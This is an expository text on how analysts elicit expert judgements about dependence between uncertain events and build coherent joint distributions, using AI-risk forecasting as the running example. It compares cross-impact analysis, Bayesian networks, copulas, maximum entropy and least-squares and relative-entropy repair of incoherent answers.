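*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six formats in two experiments: direct correlation, a verbal scale, conditional quantiles, concordance probability, conditional probability and joint probability. The participants were MBA students with some basic training in statistics, who judged pairs such as height and weight, two stocks, or a stock and a market index. Answers given as direct correlations were closest to the real data and varied least from person to person, and participants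 found this format less difficult than the alternatives.

Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. The verbal scale did well, and concordance was reasonably accurate.

Showing experts a table of joint probabilities may still be useful. According to Werner and colleagues, Moskowitz and Sarin noticed in 1983 that people gave incoherent conditional probabilities, and found that such a table improved their answers greatly. For example, the expert originally gave 0.25 for R, 0.05 for H and 0.30 for P(H|R), which fill in the table as follows.

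| | R | Not R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| Not H | 0.175 | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so she can see at once that something has to change, even if she doesn't know the formula for the bounds.

The case for asking experts directly for a correlation is weaker in other experiments. Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, tested four methods on 23 postgraduates. The pairs were male and female life expectancy in the same country, the height and weight of male students, and the average distance a type of vehicle travels before failing, paired with the distance one such vehicle travels. Everyone agreed that each relationship was positive but imperfect. The researchers therefore classed a correlation of one, zero or less than zero as inconsistent with the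 participant's beliefs, and anything below −1 or above 1 as incoherent. Each method produced 69 correlations.

| Method | Acceptable | Inconsistent | Incoherent | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 67 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| Direct correlation | 57 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Adjusted expectation | 58 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Adjusted uncertainty | 41 | 25 | 3 | 7 |

Direct calculation splits the problem in two. In the AI example, the analyst would first ask, "If revenue were $100 billion higher than you expect, how much higher would you expect losses to be?" This gives a slope, a. The second question is "If you knew that revenue would be exactly $1 trillion, what would your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for losses be?" This gives the uncertainty that would remain. If s is the standard deviation of revenue and e is the standard deviation of losses once revenue is known, the correlation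 is

a × s / √(a² × s² + e²).

This fraction lies between −1 and 1 whatever the expert answers, and it reaches either limit only if no uncertainty remains. Much of the method's near-perfect score therefore comes from the formula and is not evidence that people judged dependence well.

In the other two methods, the expert learns something about one quantity. Under adjusted expectation, she is told its true value and revises her expectation of the second quantity. Under adjusted uncertainty, she is told that the first quantity came out exactly as she expected, and she restates how unsure she is about the second. Adjusted uncertainty went wrong mainly because people reported no change in how unsure they were. Some participants thought that such news could change their expectation without making them any surer of it.

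Revie and colleagues asked for each person's own belief, so they had no right answers to compare with and say they can't tell which method came closest. They suggest that direct correlation did well in the earlier experiments partly because the students had just taken a course on correlation. Werner and colleagues list the Revie study among those that found direct correlation more accurate, but Revie and colleagues recommended direct calculation or adjusted expectation instead.

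Questions about more than two quantities are harder because the condition includes more of them. Suppose the expert thinks that if revenue is above its median, losses have a 70% chance of being above their median and spending on computer security has a 60% chance of being above its own. If the analyst then asks how likely losses are to be above their median when revenue and security spending are both above theirs, any answer below 50% would contradict her earlier ones. Few people would notice that limit without a computer.

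Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested questions of this kind on nine graduate students and five researchers. The participants judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in five zones were related to fine-particle pollution in Alabama. In one format, they gave conditional exceedance probabilities, with zones added to the condition until it covered all five. In the other, they estimated the correlation between pollution and emissions in one zone, then the ratio of each other zone's correlation to that one. They used one format on a model based on real data and the other on a model with altered correlations.

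On the real data, the average error was 0.23 for correlations and ratios and 0.43 for conditional exceedance, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the altered model, the errors were 0.46 and 0.49, respectively. Different groups used the two formats on each model, but the group with an error of 0.23 on the real data had an error of 0.49 on the altered model, so it wasn't simply the better group. The advantage of asking for correlations seems to have depended on relationships that made physical sense to the participants. This finding is tentative because each group had only seven people.

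An analyst can ask an expert the same question in several formats and average the answers. Clemen and colleagues found that this can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found gains from adding either formats or experts, though each addition helped less than the one before.

### Common mistakes in judging dependence

An expert may reverse the conditional probability she is asked for. In the expert's revised numbers, P(H|R) is 0.10, but P(R|H), the probability that rapid progress has occurred if the harm does, is 0.025/0.05, or 0.50. If she pictures AI disasters and notices that half of them follow rapid progress, she may answer 0.50 when the analyst wanted 0.10. Psychologists call this the confusion of the inverse. In 1982 David Eddy described medical experts who confused the chance that a patient with cancer has a positive X-ray with the chance that a patient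 with a positive X-ray has cancer. One explanation is that people start from whichever group comes to mind more easily, and disasters are easier to picture than rapid progress without harm.

The word "and" causes similar trouble because some people take it to imply an order in time. They hear "rapid progress and a large harm" as a question about how likely the harm is once progress has been rapid. An expert who hears it this way would answer 0.10 instead of 0.025, four times the correct joint probability.

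A causal story can also inflate a conditional probability. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 165 people whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, and 75 people said so. But 69 thought the girl was more likely to have blue eyes, and only 21 thought the mother was. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles caution that the wording may explain part of this result. Still, an expert who can easily explain how progress would lead to harm may similarly overestimate P(H|R).

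Adding detail to an outcome can make it seem more probable, even though it cannot make it more probable. In an experiment by David Lagnado and Steven Sloman, most participants thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had more than one heart attack and be over 55 than to have had more than one heart attack. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, may also explain why the AI Impacts respondents gave a higher median probability for extinction or disempowerment caused by loss of control than for extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

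People also see correlations that are absent. In 1969 Loren and Jean Chapman found that clinicians believed in nonexistent links between symptoms and personality traits. One cause is that people count the cases in which both things happened and neglect the rest. Suppose that 60 of 100 new AI models are much more capable than their predecessors, and that serious incidents follow the release of 12 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. The rate is 20% in both groups, so there is no link, but an expert who considers only the 12 incidents after big advances may see one.

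The conditional quantile format can also introduce error, because an expert who is told that revenue is at its 90th percentile may simply put losses near their 90th too. That implies a correlation close to 1. Unless the link is perfect, the best prediction for losses is closer to their median.

Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles recommend that experts explain their reasoning before giving any numbers. In the running example, experts should include ways rapid progress could prevent harm, such as by improving defences, because a single vivid scenario tends to make people overlook others. The facilitator should also explain the difference between "A if B" and "A and B", and use frequencies where possible. Experts are less likely to reverse the condition by mistake when asked "Of 100 companies that suffered an AI failure, how many used agents?" than when asked for a conditional probability.

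### Which formats work for events that happen once

These experiments used quantities whose correlations could be calculated from a population or a historical record. In a pilot study by Clemen and Reilly, 58 students judged pairs of monthly stock returns, and the right answers were calculated from 20 years of data. The correlation was 0.95 for two US stock indices, 0.74 for the carmaker Chrysler and an index of its industry, and 0.17 for Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly. But AI revenue in 2030 and crime losses in 2032 will each be observed only once, so a true correlation between them can't be calculated from data.

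Asking experts directly for a correlation may therefore not work as well for AI as its high ranking suggests. Most people have seen hundreds of tall and short people and have some sense of how weight varies with height. Weather forecasters judge correlations well, but they get frequent feedback. An AI expert has neither many past cases nor frequent feedback to draw on when judging the link between two developments that have not happened yet. A correlation can still summarise what she believes, and she might estimate it by imagining a thousand possible futures as dots on a chart. But no outcome could show whether an estimate such as 0.59 was right.

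Concordance is the least suitable question format. Clemen and Reilly give the example of a tree frog species that has only one population. To say how its size depends on temperature, an expert would have to imagine two separate populations in different climates and compare them. They warn that the format may be less useful for one-time events such as an extinction or global warming. An expert asked about AI would similarly have to imagine two worlds with different revenues.

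Asking an expert to compare companies instead of possible worlds is easier, but it is a different question. Companies that use more AI than their rivals may also have better security and lose less to crime. A world that uses more AI could still lose more to crime, because criminals would have better AI too. An expert could therefore, without contradiction, expect a negative link between AI use and crime losses across companies and a positive one across possible worlds.

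The most suitable formats for one-off developments refer to a single outcome. The quadrant question is one of them, because once the figures for 2032 are in, anyone can check whether revenue and losses fell on the same side of the expert's medians. The statistician William Kruskal called its answer "perhaps the simplest measure of association". Werner and colleagues think the question deserves more attention, but neither Clemen and colleagues nor Revie and colleagues tested it.

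Conditional exceedance gives the same number at the medians and can also be used for the extremes, but the question can't be scored if its condition isn't met. That happens half the time when the condition is set at the median, and 19 times in 20 when it is set at the 95th percentile. Conditional probabilities of yes-or-no events also need no population, but they have the same scoring problem. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.70 was a good answer, so judging experts on dependence takes many such questions.

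Analysts have already used conditional exceedance for one-off futures. For a study in Werner (2018), *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, experts judged how far rates of bacterial resistance to different antibiotics would rise or fall together in 2021. A colleague had obtained the marginal forecasts beforehand. The same thesis includes a study of whether terrorism risks in different regions are related, which matters to insurers who cover several regions. These studies show that experts will answer such questions, but showing that they answer them well would require comparing their answers with outcomes.

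## How do a few dozen answers become a full joint distribution?

An expert might answer 50 or 100 questions about how AI developments are related, but a joint distribution over just ten yes-or-no developments has 1,023 free probabilities. The analyst has to fill in the rest with assumptions. The main methods differ in both the questions and the assumptions they use.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis began with a game called Future, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966 as a promotional gift for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card showed a possible future event with a probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events (Gordon 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*). In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a computer program that played the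 game many times and counted how often each event occurred.

In the version that Gordon describes, an expert first gives a probability for each event. For every ordered pair of events, she then answers the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" Ten events require 90 of these answers and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon admits that an expert is likely to lose concentration before finishing that many.

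1. It picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether the event occurs.
2. It multiplies the odds of every other event by a factor that depends on whether the chosen event occurred.
3. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event, which gives one complete combination of outcomes.
4. It does all this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a given combination is the estimate of that combination's probability.

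In the running example, a large harm (H) has a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Rapid progress (R) raises the probability to 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, so if R occurs, the program multiplies the odds of H by 19/9, or about 2.1. If R doesn't occur, the probability of H has to fall to 0.033, or odds of 1 to 29, so the program multiplies the odds by 19/29, or about 0.66.

The 1968 program did not adjust the probabilities of other events when an event failed to occur. With R at 0.25, it would have given H an average probability of 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.0625, whenever it decided R first. The rise from 0.05 makes sense if the expert gave that figure assuming R would not happen, as some early studies asked experts to do. If she had already allowed for the chance of R, the program would have counted R's influence twice.

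A deeper problem is that experts' answers can be sensible as judgements about causes but impossible as conditional probabilities, as Gordon's own example about the chemical industry shows. Experts give a probability of 0.25 that much chemical research will move to computers, and 0.20 that returns on conventional research will decline. They raise the first probability to 0.50 if returns decline, and lower the second to 0.05 if research moves to computers. This makes causal sense, because poor returns would push companies towards computers, and computers might improve returns. But the first conditional answer gives both events a joint probability of 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.10, while the second gives 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125. If conditioning on one event makes another more likely, the reverse must also hold. Gordon's consistency check accepts both answers because it compares each one only with the two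 marginals.

The program's results don't match the answers either. When Gordon makes computerised research certain and reruns the program, the probability of declining returns comes out at 0.13, although the experts said 0.05. The random order probably explains this. In about half of the runs, the program determines whether declining returns occur before it reaches computerised research, and so uses 0.20. In the rest it uses 0.05, and the average is 0.125. The same averaging reproduces every other result of his two published tests to within 0.01.

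The program can distort even coherent answers. Suppose an expert considers three developments by 2030: AI systems run most software projects (A), design most computer chips (B) and run most laboratory experiments (C). She gives each a probability of 0.50 and says that any one of them would raise the probability of each of the others to 0.80. If A and B have both occurred, the program multiplies the odds of C by 4 twice, which makes them 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But B was already likely given A, so multiplying by both factors counts some of the evidence twice. In runs that decide C last, C occurs 85% of the time when A does, rather than the 80% the expert stated.

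### Cross-impact answers as constraints

Later researchers dropped the simulated sequence and worked directly with the probabilities of complete combinations, which this literature calls scenarios. In 1971 Norman Dalkey showed how to find scenario probabilities that fit a consistent matrix of answers. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) set out the conditions for an admissible set of probabilities and gave bounds on joint outcomes that could replace the simulation. Rakesh Sarin also proposed a way to compute scenario probabilities from expert estimates. These methods solved the mathematical problem, but experts still had to give consistent answers.

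One remedy is to ask a question that can't have different answers in the two directions. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, define a cross-impact as

C = P(H|R) / P(H) = P(R|H) / P(R) = P(R and H) / (P(R) × P(H)).

The question becomes "How many times more likely does a large harm become if rapid progress occurs?" In the running example the answer is 0.10/0.05, or 2, and the reverse question gives the same ratio, 0.50/0.25. Because the ratio is the same in both directions, each pair needs only one question, which halves the total. Ratios also expose the contradiction in the chemical example, where the ratio is 2 in one direction and 0.25 in the other.

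Salo and colleagues let the expert answer with a range. Before each new question, a computer finds the lowest and highest answers that are consistent with her earlier ones, so she can't contradict herself unknowingly. At the end, the computer searches all the joint distributions that fit her answers, instead of picking one, and reports the lowest and highest level of risk among them. This suits a regulator who must not underestimate a danger, such as a leak from a nuclear waste repository, the setting of their worked example. If the experts have said little, though, the range of risk may be too wide to be useful.

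Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, instead accept contradictory answers and look for the joint distribution that comes closest to them. They used this method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. In a four-hour workshop, experts discussed 11 uncertain factors, such as printing speed, costs and regulation. Each factor had three possible outcomes, giving 177,147 scenarios. The experts rated the links between factors on a scale from −3 to 3, skipping pairs they thought had no direct bearing on each other. The analysts then converted the ratings into ratios from one third to three.

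A laptop calculated all the scenario probabilities in under four seconds. One result was a 41% chance that 3D printing will have no great role in supplying spare parts in either peace or crisis. But even if the experts had rated every pair of outcomes, they would have given only 495 ratios, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. Many distributions fit the answers equally well, and the one the calculation produces depends on where it starts. Roponen and Salo chose a starting point that keeps the results close to uniform.

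### Bayesian networks

With a Bayesian network, experts answer fewer questions because they first say which events are linked. The network consists of a diagram, in which events are connected by arrows that never form a loop, and a table for each event. The table gives the event's probability for every combination of outcomes of its parents, the events with arrows pointing to it.

Here is a small network for five AI events. Arrows run from rapid progress to a licensing law, the theft of a leading model, and the use of AI agents in power grids. Another arrow runs from the law to the use of agents in power grids, because the law might prevent it. Theft and that use of agents each have an arrow to a large harm.

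| Event | Parents | Probabilities the expert gives | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress by 2030 (R) | None | 0.25 | 1 |
| Licensing law by 2031 (L) | R | 0.50 if R, 0.25 if not | 2 |
| Theft of a leading model by 2032 (T) | R | 0.30 if R, 0.10 if not | 2 |
| AI agents control most power grids by 2033 (G) | R, L | 0.40 if both, 0.80 if only R, 0.05 if only L, 0.25 if neither | 4 |
| Large harm by 2035 (H) | T, G | 0.25 if both, 0.21 if only T, 0.06 if only G, 0.01 if neither | 4 |

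The expert gives 13 numbers instead of the 31 that a full joint distribution over five events requires. To find the probability of any combination, the analyst multiplies one number from each row. For example, the probability of rapid progress, no law, a theft, agents in power grids and a large harm all occurring together is 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.0075. Adding up the relevant combinations gives P(H) of about 0.05 and P(H|R) of about 0.10, as in the running example.

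The 13 numbers can't be inconsistent with one another, since any probabilities in the tables give a valid joint distribution. This is convenient, but it also means the expert gets no warning if the result is not what she believes. An analyst can check for this by asking her directly for P(H) and comparing her answer with the value computed from the network.

The expert can give fewer probabilities because some arrows are missing, but each missing arrow is a claim about the world. No arrow runs from R to H, which means that once the expert knows whether a theft has occurred and whether agents control power grids, learning that progress was rapid would not change her probability for the harm. She might disagree, since a model stolen after rapid progress would be more dangerous. Adding an arrow from R to H would account for this, but it would double the last table to eight probabilities and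 bring the total to 17.

The diagram also lets different specialists fill in different tables. Security researchers could supply the row for theft and energy engineers the row for power grids. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) gives conditions under which the combined tables stay coherent as each panel of specialists learns from new data. The panels must agree on the diagram, and evidence that one panel uses must not bear on another panel's numbers.

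In their example, two events each occur in 50 of 100 observations, but they occur together in only 5. If each panel sees only the total for its own event, the combined model gives the pair a probability of 0.25, while the full table gives about 0.05. AI specialists could easily make the same mistake if, for example, security researchers and energy engineers each learned from their own half of the same incident reports.

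### Noisy-OR and other shortcuts

Large tables are the main difficulty. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives the size of an event's table as the number of combinations of its parents' outcomes, multiplied by one less than the event's own number of outcomes. A yes-or-no harm with ten yes-or-no parents therefore needs 1,024 probabilities, more than the full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no events that the network was supposed to avoid.

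The best-known shortcut, noisy-OR, assumes that each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect, so the effect fails to occur only if every cause present fails to produce it. The expert answers one question per cause, such as "How likely is a large harm if a leading model is stolen and there is no other cause?" She also gives one "leak" probability for causes not in the diagram.

In the five-event network, suppose she says 0.20 for theft, 0.05 for agents in power grids and 0.01 for the leak. With both causes present, the probability of harm is

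1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.25.

The same rule gives 0.21 for theft alone and 0.06 for power grids alone, so her three answers reproduce the four in the table. With two causes she gives only one fewer answer, but with ten she would give 11 instead of 1,024.

People may also find these questions easier. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel in which participants ran a simulation to learn how three causes made an imaginary rock defy gravity, then described what they had learned in several formats. Their answers were most accurate when they answered noisy-OR questions with a leak and least accurate when they filled in the full table directly. However, the participants had just watched the causes at work, and nobody can do that for AI risks in 2035.

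Noisy-OR fits badly when causes work only in combination. If each has almost no effect alone, as in the earlier example of a capable model, weak security and a motivated attacker, noisy-OR will give the combination almost no effect too. It also cannot represent a protective factor, such as a licensing law, unless the analyst treats the absence of the law as a cause.

Drury and colleagues consider the assumption that causes act separately too strong for most complex systems. They propose sorting the causes into groups, where causes can interact within a group but the groups act separately. With six yes-or-no causes in two groups of three, the expert would fill in two tables of eight probabilities each, for a total of 16 instead of 64. She would still have to decide which causes belong together.

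In other shortcuts, experts fill in a few rows of the table and the rest are interpolated, or experts rate each influence in words. These shortcuts also work best when the effect of one cause doesn't depend much on the other causes.

### Copulas for arrival dates

Many AI questions are about when something will happen, and reducing a date to "by 2030, yes or no" discards much of what the expert thinks. A copula keeps the expert's full distribution for each date and describes how the dates depend on each other.

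Suppose she forecasts the year when AI can do any job that people do on a laptop and the year when robots can do all the work of an electrician. Her median is 2035 for laptop work and 2045 for electrical work, and she gives the electrical work a 25% chance of coming by 2035. She also says that if laptop work comes before 2035, there is a 70% chance that electrical work comes before 2045. A normal copula, used earlier for revenue and losses, converts that 70% to a correlation of 0.59.

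How likely are both by 2035? The analyst replaces each date with the point on a standard bell curve that has the same probability below it. A 50% chance corresponds to 0 and a 25% chance to −0.67. The answer is the probability that two bell-curve quantities with a correlation of 0.59 fall below those two points:

P(both by 2035) = Φ₂(0, −0.67; 0.59) = 0.20,

where Φ₂ is a standard function that statistical software can evaluate. Independence would give 0.125, and the most that her marginals allow is 0.25. Her probability for the electrician date by 2035 therefore rises from 25% to 40% if laptop work falls to AI by then. The same calculation works for any pair of years, and it doesn't break down if she thinks that one of the developments may never happen, because it uses only the chance that each occurs by a given year.

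The normal copula is weak at the extremes. Suppose laptop work arrives so early that she had given it only a 1% chance of coming by then. The normal copula gives an 18% chance that the electrician date is also among her earliest 1%. For the earliest 0.1%, the chance is 9%, and it keeps falling towards zero at still earlier dates unless the two dates are perfectly correlated. A Clayton copula fitted to the same answer of 70% gives about 59% in both cases.

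The right copula depends on why an extremely early date would occur. If AI began to automate its own research, it might bring both dates forward at once, and a normal copula would then badly understate the chance that both would be extremely early. Werner and colleagues cite the wide use of the normal copula in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice.

A method by Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro helps experts judge the extremes. An expert lists the possible causes of an extreme outcome, then estimates how likely each is to be the reason for it and how likely each would be to make the other quantity extreme too. She might put a 60% chance on automated research as the reason for extremely early laptop automation, and 40% on a breakthrough that helps only with office work. If the first has a 50% chance of making the electrician date extreme too, and the second has a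 10% chance, the total probability is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.34. That is nearly twice what the normal copula gives for the earliest 1%. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

### Vines and non-parametric networks

With three or more dates, answers about pairs can contradict one another. For example, the third date might be the year in which most factories run without workers. If the expert's correlation is 0.80 between laptop work and electricians, and 0.80 between electricians and factories, then a normal copula requires a correlation of at least 0.28 between laptop work and factories. If the expert says 0, no normal copula can match all three numbers.

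A vine avoids this by changing the third question. It builds a joint distribution out of two-way copulas, some of them conditional on other quantities. The expert would give the first two correlations as before, then the correlation she would expect between laptop work and factories if she knew the electrician date. Any answer between −1 and 1 is coherent. An answer of 0 would mean that the electrician date fully explains the link between laptop work and factories, and their overall correlation would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64.

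Each pair in a vine can have its own type of copula, so the analyst can make two dates strongly dependent when both are early without changing the copulas for other pairs. But ten dates need 45 two-way copulas, and the last of these describes how two dates are related when the other eight are known. Few experts could say anything useful about that. Analysts often assume that there are no links deep in the vine, and that a conditional link has the same strength whatever the known dates are.

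A non-parametric Bayesian network makes the omissions explicit. It has arrows like an ordinary network, but its events are continuous quantities such as dates, and each arrow has a rank correlation instead of a table. If two arrows point to the same date, the expert gives a correlation for the first parent and then one for the second, conditional on the first. The five-event network above has six arrows, so a version with dates would need six correlations and five date distributions. Analysts usually join the dates with normal copulas because the calculations are fast, so the network usually has the same trouble with joint extremes as that copula.

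### Maximum entropy

After the expert has answered, many joint distributions may still fit. Maximum entropy is a rule for choosing one. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible combinations:

entropy = −Σ p × log p,

where the sum runs over all combinations and p is the probability of each. It is highest when all combinations are equally likely. The rule picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit every answer, so that the analyst adds as little structure as possible.

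If the expert gives only P(R) = 0.25 and P(H) = 0.05, the rule makes R and H independent, with a joint probability of 0.0125. The equivalent for copulas is the minimally informative copula, which is as close to independence as the expert's stated link allows.

The expert gave each of three events, software projects (A), chip design (B) and laboratory experiments (C), a probability of 0.50, rising to 0.80 if one of the others occurs. She never said how likely C would be if both A and B occurred, and her answers allow any probability from 0.75 to 1.

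| | Expert's answers | Gordon's program, when C comes last | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C if A occurs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C if A and B occur | Not asked; 0.75 to 1 possible | 0.94 | 0.875 |

Gordon's program also fills the gap, but it changes one of the expert's answers, whereas maximum entropy keeps them all. Maximum entropy gives 0.875 because it assumes that the three events have no joint effect beyond what the pairs imply.

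That assumption is a convention that the expert may not share. Maximum entropy would miss the three-way dependence in the earlier coin example if it were given only the pairs. The analyst can guard against this by calculating the range of values the expert's answers allow, as Salo and colleagues do. If a decision would change somewhere between 0.75 and 1, it is worth asking her one more question.

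The rule also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If nobody asks the experts for the probability of a large harm, maximum entropy sets it to 0.50, because there are two outcomes, harm and no harm. If the analyst splits the harm into "large" and "catastrophic", there are three outcomes, and the probability of harm rises to two thirds. Analysts should therefore use the rule to fill in missing links, but never missing marginals.

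### Which construction suits which AI question

The table compares how many answers one expert would have to give about ten developments. The figures for networks are for those in which no development has more than two parents, and each date distribution counts as three answers.

| Construction | Answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint distribution | 1,023 | None |
| Cross-impact, both directions | 100 | Links between pairs are enough |
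| Cross-impact, symmetric ratios | 55 | Links between pairs are enough |
| Bayesian network | Up to 35 | Missing arrows are truly missing |
| Vine of copulas, for dates | 75 | Each link has a simple, known shape |
| Non-parametric Bayesian network, for dates | Up to 47 | Missing arrows, and usually normal copulas |

The table has no row for maximum entropy because this method can complete a joint distribution from the answers to any set of questions. The question counts don't reflect differences in difficulty. An ordinary network requires fewer questions than cross-impact analysis, but some of them have two conditions, and the experts must first agree on a diagram.

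Bayesian networks are the usual choice in practice. Werner and colleagues reviewed 53 case studies and found that about 61% of dependence elicitations used them. This shows that experts can complete the task, but not that the resulting distributions were accurate. The largest group of experts, 39%, worked on the environment and ecology, where the qualitative structure is often better understood than for AI.

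Networks work well for questions about how AI might cause harm, and several risk models use them. Feedback is harder to represent because arrows can't form a loop. For example, rapid progress may lead to a disaster, the disaster to a law, and the law to slower progress. The analyst has to split progress into separate events, such as progress by 2030 and progress by 2036, and place the disaster and the law between them, and each split adds another table.

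Cross-impact ratios need no diagram or causal order, so they are useful when experts disagree about which developments cause which. They are a good way to find the strongest links among ten or twenty developments before drawing a causal diagram. For arrival dates, a non-parametric network is the option that needs the fewest answers, but the elicitor should also ask experts how likely several developments are to arrive extremely early together. If their answers differ greatly from the normal copula's probabilities, a vine can use a different copula for the affected pairs.

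## How are contradictory answers repaired?

With Bayesian networks and vines, analysts can avoid contradictions by asking only questions whose answers can't conflict. They often ask overlapping questions anyway to catch mistakes, and then they need a way to turn conflicting answers into coherent ones.

### The nearest coherent answers

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent ones that lie closest to them, measured by squared distance. If an expert stated q₁, …, qₙ, the analyst picks the coherent p₁, …, pₙ that minimise

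(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)².

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues tried an early form of this method on college students' estimates of the chances of weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the method found coherent probabilities close to them.

The principle applies to probabilities of events, so in the running example the analyst first converts the expert's two conditional probabilities into P(R and H) = 0.075 and P(H and not R) = 0.015. These add up to 0.09, but she gave 0.05 for P(H). Least squares spreads the gap of 0.04 equally over the three numbers, so P(H) rises by 0.0133 to 0.0633, and the other two fall by the same amount to 0.0617 and 0.0017. Her estimate of 0.25 for P(R) can stay the same.

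The three numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The true values are (1, 1, 0) if the harm comes with rapid progress, (1, 0, 1) if it comes without rapid progress, and (0, 0, 0) if there is no harm. Every coherent forecast is a weighted average of these three points, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle with those corners. Her answers lie about 0.023 from the triangle, and the repair moves them to the nearest point on it.

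Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence by this smallest distance. They show that for two events and their overlap, the coherent forecasts fill a tetrahedron whose four faces are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

### Small risks depend on how distance is measured

A shift of 0.0133 changes 0.075 modestly but removes almost 90% of 0.015. Least squares therefore cuts the probability of harm without rapid progress from 2% to about 0.2%, although nothing in the contradiction suggests that this answer was the mistake. If she had said 0.04 for the harm instead of 0.05, least squares would have set that probability to zero, and no later evidence could have raised it.

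Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that least squares gives the most likely coherent values if every answer contains random error of the same typical size. That assumption is hard to believe here, because an expert might easily be off by 1.3 percentage points when she says 7.5%, but the same error would be nearly as large as the answer itself when she says 1.5%.

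Relative entropy measures changes in proportion instead. In the version used by Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, the analyst minimises

Σ [p × log(p/q) − p + q],

where q is a stated probability and p its replacement. In the example, this multiplies the two parts by 0.745 and divides P(H) by the same factor. The new P(H) is √(0.05 × 0.09), the geometric mean of the two figures she gave for the harm.

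| | Stated | Least squares | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(H) | 0.05 | 0.0633 | 0.0671 |
| P(R and H) | 0.075 | 0.0617 | 0.0559 |
| P(H and not R) | 0.015 | 0.0017 | 0.0112 |
| P(H\|R) | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.224 |
| P(H\|not R) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

The two methods nearly agree on P(H), but their probabilities for a harm without rapid progress differ almost sevenfold. Suppose such a harm would cost $50 billion and a $300 million programme would prevent it. The expected loss is $83 million under least squares and $559 million under relative entropy, so the choice of method decides whether the programme is worth funding. For small risks, relative entropy is usually the safer default because it never reduces a small probability to zero to fix an inconsistency elsewhere.

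The repaired probabilities also depend on the form of the answers. If the analyst applies least squares to the expert's 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02 without converting the conditionals, P(H) comes out at 0.075 instead of 0.063.

### A guaranteed but small improvement

Least-squares repair lowers the expert's total squared error whichever events happen. An event's squared error is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these errors over many events is the Brier score, and lower is better.

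| What happens | Total error before repair | Total error after repair | Error on P(H) before | Error on P(H) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with rapid progress | 1.75835 | 1.75782 | 0.9025 | 0.8773 |
| Harm without rapid progress | 1.87835 | 1.87782 | 0.9025 | 0.8773 |
| No harm | 0.00835 | 0.00782 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 |

The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. The line from her answers to the repaired ones meets the triangle at a right angle, so for each corner

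(distance from her answers)² = (distance from the repair)² + (length of the repair)².

The squared length of the repair is about 0.0005, which equals the gain in every row. If the nearest coherent point is on an edge of the triangle, the angle may be wider than a right angle, and the gain is at least the squared length of the repair.

The guarantee covers only the total. If no harm occurs, which she thinks is by far the most likely outcome, the repair makes her forecast of the harm worse. A government that cares only about P(H) therefore can't be sure that repair will help.

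Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, generalized this result to any continuous proper scoring rule. They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, while no rival beats a coherent forecast in this way. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.60 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because saying 0.65 lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found a weaker condition than continuity under which the 2007 result still holds.

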